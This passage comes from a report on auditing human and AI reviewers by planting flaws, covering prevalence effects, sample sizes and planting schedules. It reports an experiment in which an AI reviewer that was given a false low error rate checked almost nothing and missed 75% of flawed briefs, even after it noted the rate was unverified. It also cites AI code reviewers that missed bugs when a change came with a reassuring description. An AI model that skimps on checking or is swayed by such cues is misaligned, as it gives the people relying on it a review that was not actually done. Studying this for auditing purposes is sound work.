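|---|---|---|---|
| The true rate, 30% | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0 of 12 |
| A false rate, 3% | 29 of 40 | 22.5% | 9 of 12 |
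| A false rate, 3%, with a warning that it was unverified | At least 26 of 40 | 17.5% | 7 of 12 |

When given the false rate, the reviewer checked an average of 7.2 fewer figures per brief. The 22.5% is a share of all briefs, and the miss rate among flawed briefs alone is 75%. The warning made little difference. In 26 reviews, the AI noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

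The misses came entirely from reduced effort. Across the three conditions, the reviewer corrected all 20 flawed drafts in which it looked at a line that exposed the error. It never looked at such a line in the other 16. This corresponds to a lower quitting threshold in human searchers. With a stricter criterion, the reviewer would sometimes have seen the discrepancy and let it pass.

#### What this implies for auditing AI reviewers

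Lijo's result concerns what an AI reviewer expects. People form their expectations mostly from experience, but each of his reviews ran in a separate session with no memory of earlier ones. An AI reviewer that works this way and gets no information about the error rate can't notice that flaws have become rarer, so planting more of them shouldn't change its miss rate. In another part of the study, the reviewer got no information about the drafter and checked every line of all 20 drafts.

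The error rate can affect a reviewer's behavior if the instructions mention it, or if the reviewer handles many items in one session and can see how often it has found something. Lijo's reviewer would probably check everything if its instructions gave the rate of flawed drafts as 5.5%, and almost nothing if they gave it as 0.5%. An audit that planted flaws and raised the stated rate to match would then find hardly any misses in a reviewer that misses almost everything in ordinary work. The auditor should therefore use the same instructions in the audit as in ordinary work.

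The evidence comes from one researcher and one reviewer model. The model's instructions spelled out the costs, and a reviewer that wasn't told them might weigh costs less strictly. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis before the main run but recorded them only in his own repository. Claude also helped to prepare the paper. The drafting model made no errors in 140 briefs, so he couldn't compare planted errors with natural ones. There were no planted errors at a stated rate of 2% and only one at 5%, so the experiment didn't measure misses when flaws were actually rare.

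The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The nearest human evidence Lijo discusses is a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them were correct. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took an average of 26.2 minutes, and 60% were correct. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have checked little because not much depended on the answer. Lijo points out that the published data can't distinguish these explanations. The study also didn't vary how often the AI was wrong.

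### Code

Prevalence should affect reading a code change differently from running it. An automated test that fails on a certain bug will fail whether the bug is common or rare. But a reviewer who has approved the last 50 changes without finding anything has reason to expect the next one to be fine, so she may skim it or write fewer tests. In Lijo's model, anything that makes a flaw quicker to find lowers κ and so lowers the miss rate. If tests halved κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the ideal checker's miss rate at a flaw rate of 1% would fall from 85% to 42%.

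Lijo describes the nearest evidence, an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) on AI systems that review code for security problems. The systems detected fewer problems when a change came with a reassuring description. Removing the misleading description restored detection, but warning the systems about it did not, which fits the failure of Lijo's own warning. The experiment shows that expectations can make an AI reviewer of code miss more. It does not show that rarity does, because it tested descriptions of individual changes rather than the rate of bugs across many.

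A direct test in code review would give reviewers the same buggy changes in two batches, one where half of the changes have a bug and one where 2% do. Without such a result, an auditor has to infer the effect from studies of phishing emails and visual search. Mills's method of planting bugs doesn't settle the question, because testers search for planted and natural bugs in the same program and so meet both at the same combined rate.

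### How strong the evidence is for each material

Conclusions about proofreading and content moderation also rest on inference. The effect should carry over to proofreading, which is more like visual search than most reading is, because a misspelled word is visible on the page. Moderators judge matters of degree, such as whether a joke is abusive. If they work without feedback, they might widen the category when clear abuse becomes rare, as the students on the ethics board did, and so miss less abuse.

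The table grades how likely it is that reviewers miss a larger share of flaws when flaws become rare.

| Material | Flaw rates compared | What happened to misses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 1% to 20% | Rose at 1% in one experiment, no significant change in another | Probable, size unknown |
| Headlines | Mostly true or mostly false feeds | Rose for whichever type was rarer | Well supported in direction, unmeasured at rates of a few per cent |
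| Lies | None in the evidence above | Constant if truth bias is fixed | Open |
| Proofreading | None in the evidence above | Should rise, by analogy with visual search | Plausible |
| Content moderation | None in the evidence above | Could rise or fall, depending on feedback | Open |
| Code read by people | None in the evidence above | Should rise if reviewers skim more | Plausible |
| Long documents and AI outputs read by people | None in the evidence above | Should rise, mainly through less checking | Plausible, possibly large |
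| Documents checked by an AI that receives an error rate | Stated rate of 3% or 30%, true rate of 30% | 75% missed at a stated 3%, none at 30% | Shown for one model |
| Documents checked by an AI in separate sessions without a stated rate | None in the evidence above | Should stay the same | Plausible |

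## How planted flaws change the reviewers' behaviour

Planting flaws makes them more common, which should change how reviewers behave during the audit. Reviewers who keep coming across planted flaws may search longer, look in different places or flag more readily, and they will do the same for natural flaws in the same batch. This applies to people but not to an AI reviewer that handles each item in a separate session, because it can't notice the planting. Researchers have studied these changes in behaviour using letters on a screen, pictures of blood cells and X-rayed bags.

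### Planted targets in a letter search

Becker and colleagues tested planting in four experiments with students. In the first, 102 students looked for a T in displays of 12 letters, where the rest were slightly lopsided Ls. Each student did a control block of 250 trials without feedback, in which 10% of the displays contained a T. Another block had 250 trials of the same kind plus 50 added ones.

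For 50 of the students, the extra trials came at random points in the block and always contained a T. After each one, the program circled the T in red for three seconds, whether or not the student had found it. The other 52 students did their extra trials in a row, halfway through the block. Half of these trials contained a T, and the students got feedback on all of them.

Both versions raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary trials by about the same amount. The researchers left the extra trials out of this calculation, so the gain reflects a change in how students searched. Students also took longer to answer "absent" (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76), and their false alarm rate stayed below 2.2%.

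The extra trials raised the prevalence of Ts well above 10%. The 250 ordinary trials contained 25 Ts, but students in the scattered version had 75 Ts in their 300 trials (25%), and students in the grouped version had 50 in 300 (about 17%).

Most reviewers look for more than one kind of flaw. In the second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the 150 ordinary trials, and the researchers varied the split of 50 planted targets between the two letters. The table shows how often a letter appeared, counting the planted trials, and the gain in its hit rate in the ordinary trials. The gain is the average improvement divided by its standard deviation among students.

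| Share of the planted targets that were this letter | Experienced prevalence of this letter | Gain in hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Students got better at finding a letter roughly in proportion to how often the researchers had planted it. They got no better at finding a letter the researchers had never planted, although they searched harder overall, taking about 6% longer before answering "absent" when there were planted trials.

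Dilution may have played a part, because the planted trials were added to the ordinary ones and so reduced the unplanted letter from 10% of trials to 7.5%. An auditor who plants flaws in existing items avoids this, since the batch doesn't get longer. But the experiment gives no reason to expect that planting one kind of flaw will help reviewers find another.

### Where the gain comes from

In their third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched for the same two letters in displays of 24 items. One letter made up 80% of the planted targets and the other 20%. Students found 68.0% of the ordinary targets without planting and 75.6% with it.

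The eye movements show that planting mainly reduced misses in which students never looked at the target. These fell from 17.8% of the displays that contained a target to 12.5%, which accounts for about 70% of the total improvement. The share of targets that students looked at but failed to recognise did not change significantly. Students looked at about the same number of items before giving up, 16.8 of 24 with planting and 16.5 without.

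Planting changed the order in which students looked at items. For roughly the first 12 places they looked in a display, they favoured items that resembled the letter planted more often, so when the researchers had mostly planted Os, the students looked at Qs first. Weaker guidance of attention is one proposed cause of misses at low prevalence, and this change in search order suggests that planting reverses it for whatever kind of target the auditor plants.

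It isn't settled that planted trials help by guiding the search rather than by making it longer. In the other three experiments, students did take longer to answer "absent" when there were planted trials. Becker and colleagues suggest that students whose eyes were tracked may have been trying harder throughout, so planting could do little to make them more thorough. The difference in gain between the two letters was also not statistically significant in the eye-tracking experiment, although it was in the larger second and fourth experiments.

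The fourth experiment tested whether the gain came from the feedback or from the planted targets themselves. It repeated the 80/20 design with 81 students, 38 of whom received no feedback on planted trials and so could not tell them from ordinary ones. Across both groups, the hit rate for the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The hit rate for the rarely planted letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, but this increase was not significant.

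Students without feedback gained about as much on the frequently planted letter as students with it. Saying nothing about the planted flaws therefore won't stop them from changing reviewers' behaviour. Feedback may have helped with the rarely planted letter, but the evidence is weak. The reported p value of 0.042 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The feedback group also did better overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but that comparison includes the control block, where nobody got feedback, so the group may have contained better searchers.

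Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by changing how common people think a target is. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and others that is consistent with this. The experimenters falsely told people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. People became more willing to answer "present" and found more of the rare targets, although the targets were no more common than before.

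### When planting also raises false alarms

Students in the letter experiments found more targets without making more false alarms, which would be a good result for an audit. Other experiments have found a less favourable trade-off. In 2007 Wolfe's laboratory gave people 300 practice trials of a simulated baggage search in which half of the bags contained a target. They then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 bags at 50% prevalence with feedback. The overall prevalence in the test was about 16%.

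Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that people then missed no more targets in the 2% trials than in the bursts. But false alarms also rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had made people more willing to report a target, not better at detecting one. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the bursts were the only one of the seven remedies the laboratory tried that helped people find rare targets.

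Chen and Howe's own experiments suggest why the results differ. They tested whether planting targets could replace double screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In their version, one observer read each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. These images raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Chen and Howe told the observers about the extra images, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

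Observers with planted images found more targets when the target was a T and the distractor a similar-looking L, and there was weak evidence that their d′ was higher. Chen and Howe then switched to blurred discs that stood for malignant tumours, with sharp-edged discs as the harmless distractors. Hits rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. The two protocols differed in more than planting, and only 14 people did the initial readings in each experiment, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The pattern still makes sense, because extra searching adds few false alarms when sound and flawed items are easy to tell apart once somebody looks at them. When they are hard to tell apart, a reviewer who expects more flaws will also report them in sound work.

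Telling people about the planted targets did not stop them from becoming more lenient. This matters to an auditor who must announce the audit because of fairness or employment law.

The effect of a burst also continues for a while after it ends. Evans and other researchers tested this on cytologists, and Wolfe and colleagues tested it on airport screeners. According to Chen and Howe, both groups were more willing to report a target during the burst and in the rare-target trials that followed. Unlike the volunteers of 2007, they also had a higher d′. Chen and Howe add that the effect wears off over a few dozen trials, so a reviewer who reads 30 outputs a day would return to her old habits in a day or two.

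### Gold items and crowds of annotators

Companies that pay people to label data already plant gold items, whose answers they know, on a large scale, and use them to score annotators and give them feedback. Epping and colleagues tested how the mix of gold items affects the rest of the labels. They ran the field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the six researchers, including Epping, list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app, which has a commercial interest in methods that make crowd labels more accurate.

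Epping and colleagues asked 290 participants to judge whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, the cancerous kind. A third of the pictures were gold items with feedback, and the share of these that showed blasts was 20% for some participants and 50% for others. The remaining pictures came without feedback, and 20% of them showed blasts in both groups. The 50% group therefore experienced an overall prevalence of 30% (a third of 50% plus two thirds of 20%). Half of the participants answered yes or no, and the others gave a probability on a slider.

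With gold items at 20%, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts among the pictures without feedback and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. The midpoints of these ranges give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4. With gold items at 50%, misses fell and false alarms rose, bringing the two rates much closer. Reviewers with the same d′ and equal error rates would make each error about 23% of the time.

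For an auditor, blasts in the unmarked pictures correspond to natural flaws and blasts in the gold items to planted ones. People missed fewer blasts in the unmarked pictures when the gold items contained more blasts, even though the unmarked pictures were the same in both conditions. The experiment doesn't show whether people responded to the blast rate across all pictures (30%) or the rate among pictures with feedback (50%). If feedback matters as much as the dot-sorting and melanoma experiments suggest, the gold items could influence people out of proportion to their number.

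#### Correcting the probabilities

Epping and colleagues also tried to remove the remaining bias after the event. Their method, which works only on probability judgments, uses the formula

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here p is the probability that a person or crowd gave, and f is the corrected probability. The log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], are 0 at a probability of 50% and negative below it. An α above 1 pushes judgments away from 50%, and a positive β raises all of them. The researchers chose the α and β that best fitted the gold items, whose correct answers they knew, and then applied the formula to the other pictures.

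Epping and colleagues first corrected each person separately. With gold items at 20% prevalence, this increased misses. Individuals missed 58% of blasts and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy cells. Epping and colleagues say that individual corrections are unstable when each person has seen few gold items and can overshoot when targets are rare. But the formula for the best criterion predicts similar rates. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who wants the fewest total errors at 20% prevalence should miss about 58% of blasts and wrongly flag about 5% of healthy cells. The correction may have worked as intended but increased misses because it treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm.

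Correcting the crowd's judgments worked far better. Epping and colleagues averaged nine corrected judgments for each picture and found that the averages were too cautious. In one set of labels, about 75% of the pictures that the crowd rated 29% to 43% likely to be blasts were blasts. This can happen because nine people together have more evidence than any one of them, but their average is no more confident than a typical individual judgment.

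The researchers therefore refitted the formula to the crowd's averages on the gold items. An α of 3 and a β of 2.8 (illustrative values, not theirs) would turn an average of 36% into 75% and an average of 10% into 2%. With the refitted formula, the crowd missed about 9% of blasts and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy cells. By contrast, crowds of nine that answered yes or no missed 28% of blasts when blasts made up 20% of the gold items.

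Errors in the labels carried over to AI systems trained on those labels. An image classifier trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly below the miss rate of the labels.

#### When a majority vote makes things worse

Organisations often give the same item to several reviewers and go with the majority, assuming that their mistakes will cancel out. Epping and colleagues show that this can fail when the targets are rare. In the experiment where students missed 51% of the rare blasts, taking the majority of seven answers for each picture made the miss rate even higher.

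If three people make their mistakes independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is larger than p only when p is above one half. The same is true of larger groups. The table also assumes that reviewers are equally good and make their mistakes independently.

| One reviewer misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of seven misses |
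|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |

Voting can therefore magnify the gap between miss rates in an audit and in ordinary work. The reviewer in the worked example missed 20% of flaws during the audit and 40% afterwards. If seven such reviewers had voted on every output, the miss rate would have been 3% in the audit and 29% in ordinary work. Real reviewers share blind spots, including a reluctance to flag anything when flaws are rare, so voting helps them less than the table suggests.

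### Threat images at airports

Adding artificial signals to keep people alert is a much older idea than these experiments. The psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar operators and industrial inspectors. The vigilance experiments of the time supported the idea, but they used brief signals, and it may help less with documents, which stay on the screen.

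Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, is the largest planting programme researchers have described publicly. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports generally project threats onto 1% to 4% of passenger bags, and that the European airport they studied had a target of 2.9%. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare, so nearly every threat a screener sees there is planted. Rapiscan says supervisors using its system can change how often threat images appear and which categories they come from.

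Screeners also get unusually complete feedback. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) report in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a message appears when a screener detects a projected threat, misses one, or raises an alarm when the system projected nothing. She gets no message when she misses a real threat.

The authorities have always intended the system to improve screeners' performance as well as measure it. Maguire and Dunn prepared a test plan for the US aviation authority to find out whether the projected images improve and maintain screeners' ability to detect explosives, and whether they can measure it. In 2009 the *Threat Image Projection* page on the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) website described the images as both a routine test and a way to keep officers "focused and attentive".

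Public evidence that the images improve detection is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research that found detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with those that had not, and that screeners found their work more engaging with it. Airports that adopt a system early may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one. American performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check how the frequency, timing and choice of images affect detection.

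There is better evidence that the images measure real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats, shown to 728 screeners over four years. Roughly 100 images per screener were enough for a moderately reliable score, meaning that about 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. A screener has to check about 3,450 bags to see that many images if they appear in 2.9% of bags. The images must also be hard enough that screeners catch fewer than 90% of them on average. An earlier study by Hofer and Schwaninger found unreliable scores for carry-on bags, possibly because screeners caught nearly all the images.

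Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores on projected threats also did better in these tests. This supports using the scores to compare screeners, even though screeners in another study judged about a third of the projected images to be unrealistic. The result doesn't show how many threats screeners would miss without the projection system, because they took the covert tests while still seeing projected threats every day.

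### Three biases in an audit

These experiments point to three ways in which planting can mislead an auditor, and an auditor can commit all three at once.

Planting flaws changes the conditions under which the audit measures reviewers. Even Evans and colleagues' mammogram study, which is about as close to a natural test as anyone is likely to get, changed those conditions.

According to the Boston radio station WBUR (2011), the radiologists knew that an experiment was under way but not which scans belonged to it. When one of them found cancer in an inserted scan, the researchers told her at once so that she wouldn't try to contact a patient unnecessarily.

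The inserted scans also roughly tripled the prevalence of cancer. Evans and colleagues thought this change was too small to matter, but it could matter if misses depend on the ratio between the prevalence with and without the inserted scans, rather than the difference. If the radiologists' criterion shifted by about 0.4 for each fivefold change in prevalence, as it did for Fleck and Mitroff's observers, their 30% miss rate would have been about 41% without the inserted scans. This rough estimate suggests that a low planting rate can still have a large effect on misses when natural flaws are very rare.

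An organisation that plants flaws all the time, as airports do, largely avoids this bias because the audit and the ordinary work take place under the same conditions. The measured miss rate stops applying if the planting stops or the rate of planting changes.

**Reviewers catch more of the natural flaws while an auditor is planting flaws.** This is good for whoever receives the work, but it makes the audited period unrepresentative. In the worked example, 10 of the 50 natural flaws escaped in the month with planting and 20 in the month without. An auditor who plants flaws in only one month of the year and treats that month as typical would expect 120 natural flaws to escape over the year, when the real figure is 230.

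The reviewer also wrongly flagged more sound outputs in the month with planting, 473 compared with about 130 in the month without, so somebody had to check roughly 340 extra false alarms to catch ten more flaws. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed flaw does. If reviewing resembles the letter search more than the blurred discs, there will be fewer extra false alarms.

Planting one kind of flaw does little or nothing to help reviewers find other kinds. Becker and colleagues found this with students searching for letters, and others have found it with objects. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 experiment in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of bags but did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. In research at the University of Southampton, people searching for a common target and a rare one found the common one regularly, at the expense of the rare one.

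Airport screeners may face a version of this problem. Explosives made up at least 60% of the image libraries at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, and guns made up 10% to 15%. If the system draws evenly from its library, screeners see a projected explosive in about one bag in 60 and a projected gun in about one in 300. The letter results suggest that they will get more help finding explosives than guns.

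It is uncertain how similar planted flaws must be to real ones to help reviewers find them. In the 2007 burst experiment, the bursts helped even though their guns and knives were different from the ones people later had to find. Chen and Howe also report that a frequent tool helped people find a different, rare tool. Becker and colleagues think that planting varied weapons might help people find weapons in general, but they haven't tested it. The question is open for documents, where a reviewer who keeps finding wrong revenue figures may check dates more carefully too, or may spend all her time on the revenue figures.

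This bias affects even an estimate for the audited batch itself, which Mills's method should otherwise get right. Suppose 30 of the 50 natural flaws are wrong figures and 20 are invented citations, and the auditor plants only wrong figures. The reviewer misses 20% of the wrong figures, planted and natural alike, but still misses 40% of the invented citations, as she does in ordinary work. She catches 24 natural wrong figures and 12 invented citations. The auditor divides 36 by 0.8, estimates that the batch held 45 natural flaws and concludes that nine escaped, when 14 did, including eight invented citations.

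## Choosing how many flaws to plant

An auditor who plants a handful of flaws gets a very uncertain miss rate. If she plants hundreds, she may change the reviewers' behaviour so much that the miss rate she measures is not their usual one. The right number depends largely on the natural prevalence of flaws, so she needs to estimate that first.

### Estimating natural prevalence

She can take a random sample of outputs before any reviewer sees them and check each one as thoroughly as possible, for example by comparing every figure with its source. Reading them carefully isn't enough, because she would be searching for rare flaws herself and would miss some.

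Often the sample will contain no flaws at all. *Counting the Bandages* gives the rule for this case. If k outputs all turn out to be sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that natural prevalence is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

which is close to 3 ÷ k. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 sound drafts in a row to show that prevalence is no higher than 0.85%, the level below which checking wasn't worth the time in his example. Showing that it is no higher than 0.5% takes 598.

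If the sample does contain flaws, the estimate is still rough. Finding five flaws in 1,000 outputs gives an estimated prevalence of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16% to 1.2%. That is precise enough to choose a planting rate, which mainly depends on whether flaws occur in one output in 20 or one in 200.

After an audit, the auditor can use Mills's method instead, as in the worked example. It requires nothing extra, but its estimate is wrong if the planted flaws were easier or harder to catch than the natural ones.

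Houston Forensic Science Center's *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) describes a programme in which each technical section of the crime laboratory rechecks a sample of the results it has already reported. The error rate found this way will be lower than natural prevalence, because it counts only errors that the laboratory's own reviewers missed.

### How many planted flaws the auditor needs

The number of planted flaws determines how precise the miss rate will be. For a 95% confidence interval, the auditor needs about

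n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) ÷ E²

where m is the miss rate she expects and E is the margin of error she can accept. If she expects a miss rate near 30% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0025, or 323. A margin of 10 points takes only 81, because doubling the margin cuts the number to a quarter. If she has no idea what to expect, she can use a miss rate of 50%, which gives the largest answer (385 for ±5 points).

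The planting rate determines how many outputs reviewers must read to see a given number of planted flaws. The table assumes a natural prevalence of 0.5%.

| Planting rate | Experienced prevalence | Outputs for ±5 points (323 flaws) | Outputs for ±10 points (81 flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 32,300 | 8,100 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 6,460 | 1,620 |
| 20% | 20.5% | 1,615 | 405 |

Ten reviewers who each read 30 outputs a day would need about five months to read the 32,300 outputs, a month for the 6,460 and just over a week for the 1,615. With the wider margin, they would need only 27 working days even at the 1% rate. For a first audit, a margin of ±10 points is usually enough to distinguish a reviewer who misses a tenth of flaws from one who misses a third.

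The formula doesn't work when reviewers catch everything, but the rule for clean samples does. If they catch all 60 planted flaws, the miss rate is probably below 5%. The Houston laboratory has used this kind of reasoning to test its analysts with blind samples, which are mock cases that the analysts believe are real. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, its director reported in 2017 that 189 blind toxicology samples showed an error rate below 3% for positive samples but only below 9% for negative ones, because there were far fewer negatives.

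#### Flaws that cluster in a few reviewers

A margin of ±5 points from 323 planted flaws assumes that each flaw is an independent test. If four reviewers meet about 81 each, it isn't, because a careless reviewer misses many of her 81 and a careful one misses few. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of flaws by the design effect:

1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of planted flaws per reviewer, and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike two results are when they come from the same reviewer. Suppose ρ is 0.05 and the average miss rate is 30%. Reviewers' true miss rates then typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points. With four reviewers, the design effect is 5, so 323 flaws carry as much information as 65 independent ones, and the margin grows to ±11 points. With 40 reviewers who each see eight flaws, the margin is about ±6 points. Adding reviewers therefore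 helps much more than giving the same reviewers more flaws.

This loss of precision matters if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about reviewers in general, including people the company hasn't hired yet. If the four reviewers are the whole team and she only wants their combined miss rate, the differences between them aren't a problem, as long as each reviewer's share of the planted flaws matches that reviewer's share of the work.

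Flaws can also cluster within an output. A reviewer who skims a report may miss all ten wrong figures in it, so planting ten tells the auditor little more about the miss rate than planting one. When Houston's firearms examiners get a blind case with ten cartridge casings, the laboratory counts it as one result, and the examiner has to be right about all ten to pass. An auditor can avoid the problem by planting one flaw per output.

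An auditor who wants to compare individual reviewers needs to plant enough flaws for each of them. Airport screeners' scores were moderately reliable with 100 projected threats, but an auditor using that many could measure one person's miss rate only to within about 9 percentage points if it was near 30%.

### Precision against distortion

Planting flaws densely is the quickest way to get 323 results, but it also takes reviewers furthest from their ordinary conditions. The reviewer in the worked example misses 40% of flaws in ordinary work, where flaws appear in 0.5% of outputs. If her criterion moves by 0.4 with each fivefold change in prevalence, as it did for Fleck and Mitroff's observers, an auditor with 5,000 outputs would get the measurements in the next table.

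| Planting rate | Planted flaws | Expected miss rate in the audit | Margin of error | Shortfall from the true 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 30% | ±13 points | 10 points |
| 5% | 250 | 20% | ±5 points | 20 points |
| 20% | 1,000 | 12% | ±2 points | 28 points |

The sparse audit puts the miss rate between 17% and 43%, a wide range that includes the true rate of 40%. The dense audit's range of 10% to 14% is much narrower but far too low. Collecting more outputs would narrow the ranges without moving them closer to 40%.

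On these assumptions, the total error from chance and distortion is smallest when the auditor plants flaws at a rate of 0.5% to 1%, or one to two times natural prevalence. With 50,000 outputs instead of 5,000, the best rate drops to about 0.25%, because the larger sample reduces the error from chance but not the distortion.

These figures depend on a shift that ten people showed when they looked for tools in pictures. Reviewers who check facts and get no feedback may not shift, in which case every planting rate would give the same miss rate and the dense audit would measure it with the least work. An auditor who doesn't know how her reviewers respond can plant sparsely or compare the results of more than one rate.

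### Rates that organisations use

Blind samples in forensic laboratories are the best-documented example outside airports. Houston's laboratory began in 2015 with four fake samples in its toxicology section and set a goal of having blind samples make up 5% of each discipline's caseload. Forensic Resources' *Houston in the Blind* reports a 2018 plan for 800 tests, or 5% of the laboratory's workload.

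The current rate seems to be lower. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) lists monthly goals of 12 blind samples in toxicology, seven in seized drugs and one to three in each of six other categories, or 28 in all. That is 336 a year, about 1% of the more than 30,000 requests. The 2018 plan implies a workload of only 16,000, so the laboratory may have counted differently then. By the older count, today's rate would be about 2%.

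US federal agencies that test their employees for drugs must also send blind samples to the laboratories they use, equal to at least 3% of the specimens they expect to collect in a year. J. J. Keller's *Blind Samples Submitted by an Agency* reproduces this rule, which is part of the federal guidelines for workplace testing. The revised guidelines for urine tests, SAMHSA's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023), took effect in February 2024.

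Annotation platforms plant far more flaws. On the app that Epping and colleagues studied, gold items with cancerous cells made up about 7% of the items a participant saw in one condition and 17% in the other.

An auditor looking for rare flaws shouldn't simply copy any of these rates. Houston's blind samples hardly change what an analyst sees, because mock drunk-driving cases look like real ones and positive results are common. Planting flaws in 5% of AI outputs when 0.5% have them naturally makes flaws 11 times as common. Airports also change what their screeners see by projecting threats onto 1% to 4% of bags, but they do so all the time and never need to know how screeners would perform without it.

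### Which flaws to plant

Planting one kind of flaw does little to help reviewers detect other kinds, so the planted mix should match the natural one as closely as possible. The auditor who planted only wrong figures estimated that nine flaws had escaped when 14 had. If she had planted 60% wrong figures and 40% invented citations, as in the natural mix, she would have noticed that reviewers handled the two differently.

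She can also plant the kinds in other proportions and weight the results afterwards by each kind's share of natural flaws. If reviewers miss 20% of wrong figures and 40% of invented citations, the overall miss rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40%, or 28%. Applying that rate to 50 natural flaws gives the correct count of 14 missed. She needs a larger audit to measure each kind's miss rate to within ±5 points, because 323 planted flaws split evenly between two kinds give a margin of about ±7 points for each.

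The difficulty of planted flaws needs the same treatment. Houston's laboratory plans the mix of its blind blood samples. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that in the first three years the laboratory submitted 89 samples without alcohol and 228 with it, at five concentrations from 0.08 to 0.25 grams per 100 millilitres. The manager of its firearms section inspects test-fired bullets and casings and rejects any that would be too easy or too difficult to match. The laboratory also makes a few "extreme challenge samples" that would be hard even for its best analysts. An auditor who includes flaws this hard should report them separately, since mixing them in would raise the miss rate for reasons unrelated to ordinary work.

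An auditor can adapt Houston's negative samples by also rewriting some sentences so that they remain correct. Rewriting a sentence to plant a flaw may leave traces, such as a change of style, that reviewers notice before the flaw. If reviewers flag the correct rewrites more often than untouched sentences, they are partly detecting the editing, and the measured miss rate is too low.

#### Grave flaws and small ones

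A single planting rate fails when some flaws are much rarer than others. AI outputs may contain a small error, such as a wrongly rounded figure, in one output in 20, and a dangerous one, such as a wrong drug dose, in one in 10,000. If the auditor plants flaws in proportion to these frequencies, a set of 323 will include at most one dangerous flaw, too few to estimate how often reviewers miss such flaws.

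Suppose she therefore plants 81 of each kind in 10,000 outputs. This makes the small errors about 16% more common, which should hardly change how reviewers treat them, but it makes the grave errors 82 times as common. If the reviewer in the worked example missed 40% of both kinds in ordinary work, and her criterion for each kind moved with its own frequency, she would miss about 39% of the small errors in the audit but only 9% of the grave ones. The audit would then greatly understate how often she misses the grave errors, which matter most.

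The auditor can choose the two rates separately. Small errors may need no planting, because she can find them by rereading outputs that the reviewer passed. At a natural prevalence of 5% and a miss rate of 40%, a random sample of 500 passed outputs should contain about ten missed flaws. For grave errors, even a planting rate of 0.1% would make them 11 times as common, and the reviewer would have to check 81,000 outputs to produce 81 results. Few organisations can wait that long, so they should plant grave errors more densely and treat the measured miss rate as a best case. If reviewers miss 15% of wrong doses even when these turn up every week, the organisation already knows that it needs another safeguard.

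### Scheduling the planted flaws

Reviewers shouldn't be able to predict where the planted flaws are. Early in Houston's programme, an employee unknowingly put several blind samples with nearly consecutive case numbers into one rack of blood tubes. The analyst quickly recognised them, partly because their alcohol concentrations were also similar. The laboratory now puts only one blind sample in each rack of 30 and spreads deliveries over more days.

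If each batch is limited to one planted flaw, a reviewer who has found it can relax for the rest of the batch. It is safer to choose the outputs that will contain flaws at random across the whole period, and change the selection only if chance produces an obvious cluster. Random selection also keeps reviewers from associating planted flaws with a particular topic, author or day of the week.

The auditor also has to choose whether to scatter planted flaws or group them in a block. Becker and colleagues found that both schedules worked about equally well, but they prefer scattering for practical use. Single planted trials interrupt work only briefly and provide a running record of each person's performance, which could show when somebody needs a break.

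Reviewers need time to adjust after any change in the planting rate. Wolfe and Van Wert estimated that this takes about four dozen trials, and Becker and colleagues gave students 50 practice trials at the ordinary rate before each condition. An auditor could similarly exclude each reviewer's first 50 or so outputs after a change from the results. For someone who reads 30 outputs a day, that is about two days' work. Nobody has tested whether people adjust as fast when reading long documents as when looking at pictures, so excluding a week's outputs would be more cautious.

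### Feedback and what to tell reviewers

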